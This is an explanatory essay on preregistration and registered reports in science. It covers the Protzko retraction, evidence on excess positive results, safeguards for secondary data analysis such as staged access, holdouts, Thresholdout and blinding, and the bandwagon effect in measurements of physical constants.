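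Departing from a plan is often the right decision. Researchers may find a mistake in the plan, or something may happen during the study that it doesn't cover. Van den Akker and colleagues registered a plan to count every preregistered hypothesis, then realised that including predictions of no effect would make the comparison with unregistered studies unfair. They excluded those predictions, explained why and reported the result both ways, so readers could see that the change made no difference.

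Researchers have a reason not to disclose departures from their plans. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of those who had never preregistered a study worried that departing from a plan would damage their credibility. Of those who had preregistered one, 17% said they had encountered this problem. If readers punish disclosed changes and never look for undisclosed ones, researchers who honestly report their changes will be judged more harshly than those who hide them.

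As with registry entries, someone has to compare the plan with the paper. The reviewers in *Comparing dream to reality* found it hard to tell from the plans what the researchers had intended to do. *RegCheck* (2026) describes a tool for making such comparisons in a structured way. But no comparison will catch researchers who try several analyses and then register the one that worked, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking".

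### The retraction of a paper on preregistration

In 2023 Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had looked for new effects, confirmed them in large samples and then repeated one another's experiments. The paper reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, and credited preregistration, large samples and openness about methods. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes preregistration and whose executive director co-wrote the paper, said the project had preregistered all its studies.

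In a critique quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected that the design could not show what had caused the high rate, because the project had no comparison group of studies that did without these practices. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they describe a later and more embarrassing discovery, that the project had begun as a test of the "decline effect", the tendency of findings to fade as scientists investigate them further. One of the project's researchers had proposed that merely investigating a phenomenon might weaken it.

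The team had preregistered their test of that hypothesis, and the results did not support it. They put most of this analysis in the supplement and wrote the paper about replicability instead. They had not preregistered the measures and analyses of replicability, although the paper stated that they had.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024), who had already criticised the paper on a blog, was one of the reviewers in that investigation and describes it in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* The paper also claimed that the pilot studies, in which the laboratories first found their effects, were preregistered, but Hullman could find registrations for only a handful. She adds that the paper was inconsistent about whether its "original discoveries" were the pilots or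 the later confirmatory studies, so she could not establish that the replication rate was high.

The retraction removes a prominent piece of evidence that preregistration improves replicability, though it does not show that preregistration fails to do so. The case also shows how preregistration can work as a check. Because the original plan was public, Bak-Coleman and Devezer could demonstrate that the paper's subject had changed. But they did so only after publication, even though two peer reviewers had already complained about the lack of detail on the pilots.

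### The objection from weak theory

Some psychologists think that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue that a statistical test is informative only if the statistical model accurately represents the theory behind it, which in psychology it often does not. They imagine a researcher who picks a prediction at random and happens to be right. Nobody would trust such a theory to predict the next experiment, even if the researcher had preregistered the prediction. They also see no reason why writing a plan should help anyone think of a better theory. They argue that a strong theory determines which comparisons to make, which removes the problem of choosing among many tests. They also accept explanations that researchers think of after seeing the data, provided that researchers then test them just as rigorously.

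The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers answered a preprint of the paper sentence by sentence in *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*. He thinks the purpose of preregistration is to stop researchers from using the same data both to find and to test a hypothesis, though he agrees that a plan cannot rescue a weak theory and that bad studies can be preregistered. People need this protection because a hypothesis that fits the data seems more plausible in hindsight. An ideal reasoner who had assigned a probability to every possible hypothesis in advance, and who saw all the data, would not need it. Wagenmakers challenges the critics to name a psychological theory that leaves no choice of analysis, and doubts that they can. Even astrophysicists, whose theories are much stronger, sometimes hide the data from their analysts.

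Wagenmakers is more convincing on whether preregistration is redundant, because Szollosi and colleagues do not show how psychologists could avoid this bias without it or something similar. But their objection still limits what a successful prediction can prove. In a large enough study, almost any two groups will differ slightly, so a theory that predicts only which group will score higher has about an even chance of being right by luck, however strict the analysis plan.

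Registering a forecast that the next AI model will beat the last one on a popular benchmark does little to test the reasoning behind the forecast. New models usually score higher, so the forecast would probably come true whether or not the reasoning was sound. Predicting the size of the improvement, or a benchmark on which the new model will do worse, would test that reasoning more rigorously.

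## Registered reports: accepting a paper before its results exist

Researchers who preregister a study and get a null result still have to find a journal that will publish it. With a registered report, researchers collect data only after a journal has agreed to publish the paper.

### Two rounds of review

Suppose the team testing the blood-pressure drug wants to publish its trial as a registered report. Chambers and Tzavella (2022) describe the steps in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*. The team first sends the journal its research question, theory, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the study could answer it. They can ask for a larger sample or a better comparison group, because the team hasn't recruited any patients yet. If the plan satisfies the editor, the journal grants "in-principle acceptance",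 which commits it to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the team follows the plan and draws only conclusions that the evidence supports. The team usually deposits the approved plan in a repository and then starts the trial. After that, it can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

When the trial is over, the team adds the results and a discussion to the approved introduction and methods. Reviewers then check only whether the team kept to the plan and whether its conclusions follow from the results. If a reviewer notices a design flaw that everyone missed in the first review, the team usually just has to discuss it in the paper. The team can also report analyses it thought of after seeing the data, if it labels them as exploratory.

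A journal needs protection against having to publish a botched study, so the reviewers and the team can agree in advance on quality checks, such as blood tests to confirm that patients took the drug. These checks must not depend on whether the drug worked, or the journal could use them to reject null results. Chambers edits registered reports at three journals, and at the time of the 2022 paper none of them had ever rejected one at the second stage. The journals had kept their promise to authors, but they had also never rejected a finished study for departing from its plan.

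### What acceptance in principle adds to a plan

Chambers, a neuroscientist at Cardiff University, had his first paper rejected in 1999. In *A vaccine against bias*, he recalls that one reviewer praised the methods but thought the findings unimportant. Preregistration would not have helped him, because the reviewers would still have seen the results before deciding. Authors know this, and Franco and colleagues found that many of them don't write up null results. Others may depart from their plan to get a publishable result.

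In-principle acceptance changes the incentives for journals and researchers. The journal has to decide before it can prefer one result to another. It can still be selective about the question, and *Nature Human Behaviour* accepts only plans that address important ones. Researchers who get a null result already have an accepted paper, so they would lose a publication by abandoning it, and a positive result would not improve their chances of publication. They may still want their theory to be right, or hope that a positive result will attract more citations. But Chambers and Tzavella cite an analysis in which 70 registered reports received at least as many citations as comparable ordinary papers.

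At least 13 journals have tried a weaker version called results-blind review. The authors complete the study as usual, but the reviewers and editors decide whether to accept the paper without seeing the results. This stops the journal from favouring positive results. However, the authors already know the results, so they may have tried several analyses or decided not to submit the paper.

### From parapsychology to *Cortex*

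The psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested in 1966 that journals should judge research by its procedures alone. The first journal known to do this was the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which published registered reports from 1976 to 1993. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces the policy to Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, who argued in 1974 that experimenters should not begin a study until an editor had promised to publish it, whatever the outcome.

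The journal also published ordinary papers, which let Wiseman and colleagues compare the two formats. An assistant removed the page that identified the registered reports, so the two researchers recording the results did not know which format they were reading. In the 25 registered reports, 11 of 131 tests were significant (8.4%). In the 35 ordinary papers, 66 of 232 were (28.4%). Neither the type of psychic ability nor the date of publication explained the difference.

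The rate in the registered reports was close to the 5% that chance would produce if psychic abilities do not exist, and its 95% confidence interval (4.0% to 16.8%) includes 5%. The rate in the ordinary papers was more than five times what chance would produce. But authors chose which format to use, and those who chose registered reports may have run better experiments. The journal's rules were also looser than modern ones. It had no second review, and as far as Wiseman and colleagues know, it did not keep the original plans, so nobody can check whether authors followed them.

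Mainstream psychology adopted the idea much later. Chambers proposed it to the journal *Cortex* in 2012, and *Cortex* and two psychology journals launched the format in 2013. Chambers (2019) counted three participating journals at the end of 2013 and 154 in 2018, and there are now more than 300. Authors have been slower to use the format. Chambers and Tzavella counted 295 journals that offered registered reports, but only 81 had published any, with 483 completed papers between them.

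### Why 96% is too high

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers chosen at random from those that used a phrase such as "test the hypothesis". The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Replications may have lowered the share of positive results in the registered reports. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, notes that 58% of Scheel and colleagues' registered reports were replications, compared with 3% of their ordinary papers. Without the replications, the share of positive results was 50% in the registered reports and still 96% in the ordinary papers. Only about 30 registered reports remain, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third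 to two thirds, though even two thirds would be far below 96%.

The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. Suppose that a share q of the hypotheses that psychologists test are true. Studies of true hypotheses give a positive result at a rate equal to their power, and studies of false hypotheses do so 5% of the time. If researchers publish everything and analyse it as planned, then:

expected positive rate = q × power + (1 − q) × 0.05

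| Share of hypotheses that are true | Positive results at 90% power | Positive results at 50% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 50% |
| 75% | 69% | 39% |
| 50% | 48% | 28% |
| 0% | 5% | 5% |

Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had 90% power, only 90% of the results would be positive, or about 137 of the 152 ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues found about 146. Chance would produce a surplus that large less than 1% of the time. Psychologists could reach 96% honestly only if they almost never tested a false hypothesis and their studies had even more than 90% power. Many psychology studies are too small for that. It is much more likely that negative results went unpublished, or that researchers made them positive by changing the analysis. Researchers can also write the hypothesis after seeing the result, known as HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), and such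 a hypothesis is almost certain to fit.

Suppose that ordinary studies also gave positive results 44% of the time and that all of these were published. For non-publication alone to produce the 96% rate, researchers and journals together would have to publish only about 3% of the negative results. In the social science survey experiments that Franco and colleagues traced, researchers were about three times as likely to publish strong results as null ones. That ratio would raise 44% to only about 70%. So if the hypotheses in ordinary papers and registered reports were equally good, either psychologists leave far more of their null results unpublished than the researchers in that sample did, or they also adjust many of their analyses and hypotheses.

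For the registered reports, the same formula with 90% power and a positive rate of 44% gives q = (0.44 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 0.46, so a little under half of the hypotheses would be true. But this estimate depends heavily on the assumed power. O'Mahony cites a survey in which only about 40% of journals offering the format had a power requirement. Researchers may also choose their sample sizes using published effect sizes, which are often exaggerated. A study designed to have 90% power for an effect twice as large as the real one has only about 37% power. If all the registered reports had power that low, fewer than 44% of their results would have been positive even if every hypothesis had been true. Their lower success rate therefore doesn't show that most of their hypotheses were false.

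### Whether authors choose the format for doubtful hypotheses

The 90% ceiling applies to any set of hypotheses, so Scheel and colleagues' figure for ordinary papers is good evidence of selection regardless of the results in registered reports. It is harder to show that the format itself reduces selection. Chambers and Tzavella acknowledge that researchers may save their riskier hypotheses for registered reports, because they know the journal will publish the paper even if the hypothesis fails. The format may also attract researchers who would have been careful anyway.

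For riskier hypotheses to fully explain the low rate of positive results in registered reports, authors would have to choose hypotheses that are true about 46% of the time for registered reports and nearly always true for other papers, assuming 90% power. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference in the same direction could account for part of the gap.

In her doctoral project at Cardiff, O'Mahony made a closer comparison. She paired each of 170 registered reports in psychology and related fields with two ordinary papers, almost always from the same journal and from the same issue or a nearby one. Among those, she chose the papers most similar in topic and design. On average, the results at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% of those in an ordinary paper. The figures for full support were 35% and 62%.

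This comparison deals with two weaknesses in the earlier one. Only three of the journals in Scheel and colleagues' sample had supplied both kinds of paper, so the registered reports might have come from journals with stricter policies. Researchers might also put their successful hypotheses first in ordinary papers. O'Mahony counted every hypothesis, which may partly explain why her rate for ordinary papers is 78% and not 96%. Unlike 96%, a rate of 78% doesn't prove selection by itself, since honest researchers with 90% power could reach it if 86% of their hypotheses were true.

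O'Mahony's comparison has other problems. Direct replications of other teams' work appeared in 28% of the registered reports in her sample and 3% of the ordinary papers. She and her assistants knew which kind of paper they were reading, and she had not preregistered the project. Chambers, who has promoted the format for a decade, was one of her supervisors. Most importantly, she had no measure of how plausible the hypotheses were, which can differ greatly even between two papers on the same topic. Chambers and Tzavella suggest that future studies compare the plausibility of hypotheses in the two formats, and compare papers in both formats by the same authors.

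Van den Akker and colleagues, who excluded registered reports, found almost no difference in positive results between preregistered and other studies. The contrast with O'Mahony's gap of 32 percentage points suggests that a plan has much less effect when the journal decides whether to accept a paper after seeing the results. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, also judge the evidence to be much clearer for registered reports than for preregistration. They note that some studies that appear to favour preregistration, including Schäfer and Schwarz's comparison of effect sizes, counted registered reports as preregistered studies.

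The promise to publish may not account for all of the benefit, however, because reviewers also make authors write better plans. The parapsychology registry at Edinburgh reviews plans without promising publication, and Wiseman and Watt (2026) found that studies registered there supported a much smaller share of their hypotheses than unregistered studies did.

Separating the effect of the format from the choices of its users would require assigning studies to it at random. *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek, 2022) outlines such a trial, but the comparisons so far are observational. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (SIPS, 2026), a review of research on the format in psychology, still describes the evidence as limited and says the benefits may depend on how well reviewers do their job, which few researchers have studied.

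### Quality and adherence to the plan

Soderberg and colleagues (2021) tested whether registered reports are also better research. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes how they recruited 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The raters judged the registered reports to be much more rigorous and better overall, and saw no clear difference in novelty or creativity. The organisers tried to hide which papers were registered reports, but O'Mahony notes that most raters guessed correctly, so enthusiasm for the format could have influenced their scores. Enthusiasm probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because raters who said they were neutral or sceptical about registered reports also preferred them.

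Registered reports also do better on more objective measures, though many still fall short. In O'Mahony's sample, 81% of registered reports and 47% of ordinary papers explained how the authors had decided on their sample size. Chambers and Tzavella cite a study of 35 registered reports in psychology whose authors had shared their data and code. Although these reports had been through two rounds of review, other researchers who reran the analyses could reproduce the results of only 57% of them. That was still higher than the 31% found in an earlier study of ordinary papers.

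Reviewers do not seem to have made hypotheses clearer. On average, O'Mahony could clearly identify 69% of the hypotheses in registered reports and 68% in ordinary papers. She suggests that HARKing may make hypotheses in ordinary papers look clearer, since authors who already know the result can write a very precise hypothesis. In a registered report, a vague hypothesis leaves the authors some freedom to decide afterwards whether their results support it, and reviewers may not catch this in the second review.

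Outsiders can't check whether authors kept to the plan unless the plan is public. A 2018 analysis found that only half of the 70 journals it covered required authors to publish the approved plan, partly because other journals had copied the original rules at *Cortex*, which did not require this. By the time of Chambers and Tzavella's paper, 87% of journals with published policies made the plan public. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis in which only 15 of 92 brain-recording papers fully followed their registered plans. That figure combines registered reports with ordinary preregistrations, so it doesn't show whether the second review improves adherence.

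### Delay and exploratory work

The first review typically delays data collection by several months, which is a serious problem for researchers on short contracts or with grants they must spend quickly. Clinical researchers can wait even longer, because the journal and the ethics committee may both insist on approving a precise plan, and each change one requests can send the researchers back to the other. Researchers who want to predict the behaviour of a forthcoming AI model would also have a fixed deadline, since the developer might release the model while reviewers were still discussing the plan.

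A high power requirement also makes studies more expensive. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 90% power, a study needs about 525 people per group, a third more than for 80%. This does not seem to have excluded junior researchers at *Cortex*, even though they have less money and time. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers led 78% of the registered reports submitted there, compared with 67% of a sample of ordinary papers.

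Registered reports suit studies that test a definite hypothesis. They are a poor fit for exploring a new subject, because researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for can give reviewers little to approve. Still, most of the registered reports in O'Mahony's sample included some exploratory analysis, compared with about half of the ordinary papers, and they distinguished it more clearly from the planned tests. The ordinary papers may have contained just as much exploration but presented it as a test of a hypothesis.

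Registered reports can also work without a hypothesis if the researchers know what they will measure and how they will interpret it. Chambers and Tzavella give the example of a marine biologist who specifies which findings would lead to which conclusions, then measures fish, plankton and organic matter to assess the health of an ecosystem. When researchers cannot foresee every decision that the data will require, Chambers and Tzavella suggest that the researchers register a more general plan and hide the answer from themselves during the analysis.

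## Preregistration when the analyst has already seen the data

Many researchers only analyse data that already exist, such as surveys, medical records or censuses, so the date on their analysis plan doesn't rule out pre-hacking, which means registering an analysis that has already worked. Most know something about the dataset, from having used it or read papers based on it, but not the answer to their new question. The value of their preregistration depends on what they knew when they made it.

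### Levels of prior knowledge

PCI Registered Reports, part of the Peer Community In network, reviews registered reports independently of journals, and some journals automatically accept the papers it approves. It considers studies of existing data, but grades them by how much of the data the authors have already seen.

| Level | What the authors have seen when they submit the plan | What supports this |
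|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing, because the data do not exist yet | The data's absence |
| 5 | Nothing, because they have not accessed the data | Proof |
| 4 | Nothing, because they have not accessed the data | The authors' word |
| 3 | Nothing, although they have accessed the data | The authors' word |
| 2 | Some of the data, but not all the key variables | The authors' word |
| 1 | The key variables, but not the planned analyses | The authors' word |
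| 0 | The outcome of the planned analyses | Not eligible |

Authors at Levels 4 and 5 know equally little about the data, but only those at Level 5 can prove it. At Levels 1 and 2, authors usually have to add a safeguard, such as a stricter significance threshold or an analyst who cannot see the real results. The platform prints the level beside the paper's abstract, and a paper that uses several datasets gets the lowest level among them. Authors who have to start collecting data on a fixed date may do so while the plan is still under review, but they drop from Level 6 to Level 3 or below.

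The scale mainly concerns raw data that researchers have seen themselves. A team that has read other people's papers on a survey could still claim Level 4, even if those papers strongly suggest the answer. AI developers who test partly trained versions of a model and then predict how the finished model will behave would be similarly hard to grade.

### How one correlation can steer a plan

*Preregistration of secondary data analysis* (Van den Akker, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how earlier work with a dataset can hint at the result of a new analysis. Two imaginary researchers want to know whether religious people do more voluntary work. They plan to use the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, which has followed 10,317 people who graduated from high school in 1957. They have never looked at its questions on religion or volunteering, but in an earlier study of the same people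 they found that agreeable participants also described themselves as more trusting, considerate and cooperative. Research on other datasets links agreeableness to religiosity, so the researchers can guess that religious participants will turn out to be more helpful.

An invented example shows how much this guess could matter. Suppose that agreeableness correlates at 0.3 with both religiosity and volunteering, and that religion has no other connection with volunteering. Religiosity and volunteering will then correlate at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Under the plan, about 1,400 people are expected to give usable answers, which gives a standard error of about 0.027. A simple test of religiosity against volunteering would be significant about 92% of the time, but a test that adjusted for agreeableness would be significant only 5% of the time.

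Researchers who wanted a positive result could therefore leave agreeableness out. Even if they registered a detailed plan before opening the volunteering data and followed it exactly, readers would have no way of knowing that one correlation had made success almost certain. Researchers might also leave agreeableness out honestly, because the simpler test seemed more natural.

The imaginary researchers instead declare what they know and adjust for agreeableness. But the questions they list for agreeableness are about being talkative, reserved or shy. Psychologists normally use such questions to measure extraversion, so the adjustment might not remove the effect of agreeableness. Readers can at least spot the problem, because the plan lists every question.

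### Declarations, access logs and gatekeepers

The Wisconsin example comes from a template of 25 questions for preregistering analyses of existing data, which the Center for Open Science offers on its registry. Each author reports when they downloaded the data and when they first looked at it. They also list every paper and talk they have based on the dataset, relevant work by close colleagues, and anything else they know that might bear on the result. Authors who already know the association they want to test should give up the confirmatory test or run it on other data. Those with only indirect knowledge can go ahead but must report what they know.

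*The influence of minority stress-related experiences on mental wellbeing*, a registered report from 2023, follows this approach. It states that the researchers had already used the first wave of a survey of adolescents and had found signs of poorer wellbeing among gender and sexual minorities.

Such declarations depend on memory and honesty. Van den Akker and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may have knowledge they are not aware of, and that some may lie. Their template ends with a formal statement that the researchers have answered as well as they can and have registered no other plan for the same hypotheses and data. Van den Akker and colleagues think few researchers would break such a promise, but they offer no evidence on how many do.

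Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis*, would prefer evidence of prior access to come from whoever manages the data. A data manager could keep an electronic log of who downloaded which variables and when, and researchers could link to it in their plan. Many datasets have no such log, and even a complete one would record only downloads, not results an analyst heard about from a colleague.

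A data manager can also withhold data until researchers have committed to an analysis. *Reducing bias in secondary data analysis* (Thibault, Kovacs and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a team that requests 15 variables on 10,000 people. The manager first releases all 15 variables for a random 1,000. The team explores these freely, writes the code for its final analysis and registers it publicly. It receives the rest of the data only after registering the code. It can still change the analysis afterwards, but anyone can compare the published version with the registered code. The stricter British platform OpenSAFELY has researchers write their code on simulated health records. The platform publishes the code and runs it on the real records, which the researchers never see.

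Thibault and colleagues surveyed people who had applied to use a large British study of parents and children. Of those who gave an opinion, 55% agreed that the study's managers should test staged access, and 10% disagreed. However, 26% said they would be less willing to use the data if staged access were compulsory. Only 9% of those invited completed the survey, and people who care about research methods were probably more likely to reply. A team can go through staged access only once with the same variables, because it ends up with the full data.

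### What a split sample costs

Researchers can split a dataset at random, look for ideas in one part and test them on a holdout, the part they have not examined. Baldwin and colleagues suggest exploring about 35% of the data. They recommend having an independent data manager make the split, and also repeating the test on a different sample, since both parts share any peculiarities of the original sample.

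Testing a hypothesis only on held-out data reduces statistical power. Suppose a hospital has records of 788 patients, half of whom took the new blood-pressure drug, and the drug's true effect is 0.2 standard deviations. A test on all the records has 80% power. If the researchers explore 35% of the records, a test on the remaining 512 has 62% power. With an even split, it has 51%. For 80% power with a 65% holdout, they would need about 1,212 patients.

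Researchers lose more power if they take forward only the results that look significant in the exploratory part. With 35% of the records, the real effect would reach significance there about 38% of the time. It would have a 62% chance of doing so in the holdout, so it would pass both tests only about 24% of the time (0.38 × 0.62). Some of the people Thibault and colleagues surveyed worried that researchers would drop a good question because a small subset showed nothing. Thibault and colleagues reply that the subset is for writing the code, not for choosing the question.

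In the basic version of Thibault and colleagues' proposal, the final analysis covers the full dataset, including the part the researchers have already explored. This preserves statistical power, but chance patterns in the explored part can influence the final result. Suppose there is no real effect, but the estimate from a 10% subset happens to lie two standard errors from zero. The full dataset then has about an 8% chance of showing a significant effect in the same direction, compared with 2.5% for a non-existent effect that nobody had looked for. Thibault and colleagues say the final analysis could leave out the explored data, at least when a team needs to explore as much as half of the dataset.

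### Using a holdout more than once

An ordinary holdout gives a fair test only once. If an idea fails and the researchers revise it, the new idea depends on what they learned from the holdout. People who build machine-learning systems often adjust a system after each score on the same test data, and entrants in competitions such as ImageNet, which tests image recognition, may do so many times. Some adjustments raise the score only because they fit chance features of that data.

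Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, reduce this problem by limiting what analysts learn from each test. Software guards the holdout, and the analysts can reach it only through a procedure called Thresholdout:

1. The analysts explore the training data as they like and find, for example, a rule that correctly predicts which patients will respond to a drug 70% of the time.
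2. They submit the rule, and the software calculates its accuracy on the holdout.
3. If the two figures are close, the software confirms this and reveals nothing else.
4. If they are far apart, the rule has overfitted, meaning that it fits accidents of the training data. The software returns a noisy estimate of the rule's true accuracy and deducts one from a fixed budget of failures.
5. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

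The noise relies on differential privacy, a set of techniques for releasing statistics that reveal very little about any single record. Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument for why short answers help. If analysts receive k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers, so the answers can lead to at most 2^k different analyses. If each analysis has a probability β of misleading the analysts, the overall risk is at most 2^k × β. Ten answers allow up to 1,024 of what Gelman and Loken call forking paths, so to guarantee an overall risk of at most 5% this way, the analysts would need a threshold of about 0.00005 for their final test.

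Confirmations use up much less of this allowance than failures. If 100 checks can include at most two failures, there are only 5,051 possible sequences of answers, compared with 2^100 if any number could fail. Thresholdout has the same advantage. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of failures it can absorb grows only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticises this limit and proposes an alternative that can also test more kinds of hypotheses. Thresholdout's guarantee also assumes that the records are independent draws from one population, and the guarantee fails if the analysts can get a copy of the holdout.

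### Committing before the data come out

If the data are not yet available, nobody has to trust the researchers or any software. The economist David Neumark used this approach in *The Employment Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Increases* (2001). Economists disagreed about whether minimum wages destroy jobs, and Neumark noticed that the same authors tended to get the same kind of answer each time. He suspected that they, himself included, might unconsciously favour analyses that agreed with their expectations. A journal invited researchers on different sides to submit plans for data they had not seen, but other prominent participants in the debate declined.

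The US government raised the federal minimum wage in October 1996 and again in September 1997. In April 1997 the Census Bureau told Neumark that it would release the employment data for October 1996 at the end of May. He sent the journal his plan before then, and answered the referees' comments before downloading any data. Researchers who register predictions about an AI model before its release rely on the same kind of timing.

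Neumark found no clear effect on teenagers as a whole, but evidence of job losses among less educated young people. Among 16- to 24-year-olds who had left education without finishing high school, a minimum wage rise that affected an extra 10% of workers cut employment by about 2 percentage points, or 3.9%. The plan had said only that he would "consider" looking at this group. He also reported results for only one of his two measures of the minimum wage, because the other was too imprecise to be useful. He disclosed both points, but they show that even a plan written before the data came out can leave important choices until afterwards.

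Waiting also meant giving up all the earlier data. Neumark had four years to work with, and in 1996 the minimum wage rose by the same 50 cents in all but seven of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, which left few differences between states to compare. A later study, *Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Policies in California and Nationwide*, is a reason for caution about the result for less educated workers. Neumark and Yen again registered a plan before the data came out, but this time the national data showed some job losses among teenagers and none among people who had dropped out of high school. The two studies examined different increases, so both results could be right, but each may also have picked up some noise.

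### Scrambled data

Researchers can also plan their analysis using real data with the result hidden. *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration* (Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen, 2025) describes how this works in psychology. A data manager shuffles the outcome scores among the participants, which removes any link between the treatment and the outcome. The analyst can still see how the scores are spread, how many are missing and who failed the comprehension questions. The analyst writes and registers the full analysis, then receives the real data. Particle physicists have long used their own blinding methods.

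Shuffling sometimes hides too much, because researchers may need to know how other variables relate to the outcome before they can choose a suitable model. Baldwin and colleagues also suggest releasing the real data without the outcome. Researchers can then check how the remaining variables relate to each other, but this has the same problem as the Wisconsin example. If they know that agreeableness predicts volunteering, they can learn something about the answer by checking whether religious people are more agreeable. A data manager can also swap or disguise the names of the treatment groups. This is weaker than shuffling, because the analyst can still see whether the groups differ and could choose the analysis that makes the difference significant.

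Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers compared blinding with preregistration in a project they summarise in a Bayesian Spectacles blog post, *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being* (2022). They recruited 120 teams to analyse a new survey of 10,535 people in 24 countries. The teams had to say whether religious people report higher wellbeing, and whether this depends on how normal religion is in their country. Before receiving the real data, 61 teams preregistered a plan and 59 developed one using a blinded version.

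Teams that preregistered and teams that used blinding reported about the same amount of work. The estimated probability of departing from the plan was 38% with preregistration and 20% with blinding. Ten of the 11 teams that changed their rules for excluding participants had preregistered, as had eight of the nine that changed how they measured religiosity. This makes sense, because problems with missing or strange answers are visible in shuffled data but hard to foresee without any data.

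The teams reported their own departures, however, and the project did not test whether blinding makes results more accurate. Both groups committed to a plan before seeing the real results, so neither could tailor its plan to them. The first question also left little room for bias, since all but three teams found that religious people reported higher wellbeing. The study is good evidence that blinding helps researchers write plans they can keep to, which matters because so many preregistered studies depart from theirs. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen now recommend using both methods for replications. The original researchers could then object to the quality of the data before they know whether it supports their finding. Blinding would not settle disagreements of principle, such as whether people recruited online today are comparable with those recruited several years ago.

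### Whether such plans deserve the name

Common definitions of preregistration allow the data to exist already. *Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, 2017) defines it as fixing the questions and the analysis plan before observing the outcomes. A guide by Binney and colleagues advises researchers to register a plan before the study begins if possible, and certainly before they analyse the data. Some journals are stricter and accept registered reports only at Level 6, which means that the data do not yet exist.

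Baldwin and colleagues describe arguments for and against preregistering an analysis of data the researchers have already used. A plan still commits them to one analysis. The imaginary Wisconsin team knows about agreeableness but has not seen how its results would change with a different rule for extreme answers, so fixing that rule in advance prevents the team from choosing it based on the results. But a plan cannot undo choices the researchers have already made after seeing the data, and calling it a preregistration may give the results more credibility than they deserve.

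Both points are right, but they apply to different levels. At Levels 3 to 5, if the authors' statements are true, their plan limits them almost as well as a plan for new data would. The exception is what they have learned from other people's work. At Levels 1 and 2, the plan limits them only partly, so calling it a preregistration without giving the level would mislead readers. At Level 0, the plan describes an analysis whose result the authors already know.

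Baldwin and colleagues think a multiverse analysis gives better protection when researchers have already used the data. The researchers run every defensible version of the analysis, sometimes thousands, and report all the results. This makes it much harder to select a favourable version, but the researchers still decide which versions are defensible. A team that knew about the correlation in the Wisconsin data could leave agreeableness out of every version.

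A reader deciding whether to trust a plan for analysing existing data should first look for evidence that does not come from the authors. The best such evidence is a public release date later than the plan, as in Neumark's study, or a data manager's record that none of the authors had access. The reader also needs a statement of what each author already knew, since neither a release date nor an access record shows this. Registered code is more useful than a written description because anyone can run it to check whether it gives the published result. If the data have been publicly available for years, the authors cannot prove that they never opened the file, and the most convincing evidence is the same result in a new sample.

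## Agreement with earlier values in measurements of physical constants

Physicists have measured constants such as the speed of light many times, usually with growing precision. A precise modern value shows how far off each earlier result was, and in which direction, so physicists can check whether published values influenced later measurements. Psychologists can rarely do this, because they seldom learn the true size of an effect. The bandwagon effect is the tendency of new measurements to fall closer to earlier published values than their errors would allow if the measurements were independent.

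An honest error shared by several laboratories can look like a bandwagon effect. If ten laboratories take the viscosity of air from the same faulty table, all ten results will be wrong in the same direction, even if no laboratory knows what the others found. But the results should still scatter around the shared wrong value by about as much as their stated random errors imply. Results steered towards a published number will scatter less than that, but so will results from cautious laboratories that overstate their errors. A laboratory changing its result after hearing of another's would be better evidence of a bandwagon effect.

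### How valid corrections can produce a wrong answer

Suppose the true value of a constant is 100, and laboratory A publishes 90. Laboratories B to E then measure it in turn, each with a stated error of 4. Each laboratory's apparatus starts with some faults that raise the reading and one that lowers it. The laboratory looks for faults only while its reading differs from the average of the earlier results by more than 4. The example leaves out random error.

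| Laboratory | Average of earlier results | First reading | Faults it corrects | Published result | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90 | 106 | +9, +5 | 92 | −8 |
| C | 91 | 101 | +6 | 95 | −5 |
| D | 92.3 | 103 | +7 | 96 | −4 |
| E | 93.3 | 100 | +3 | 97 | −3 |

Laboratory B's reading falls from 106 to 97 when it corrects one fault, and to 92 when it corrects another. It stops there because 92 is close enough to 90, so it never finds the fault that lowers its reading by 8. Laboratory E's first reading is exactly right because its two faults cancel out, and its search for errors makes the result worse. Every correction in the table is valid, but every published result is too low. A laboratory that happened to correct the lowering fault first would move further from the average, keep searching and reach 100.

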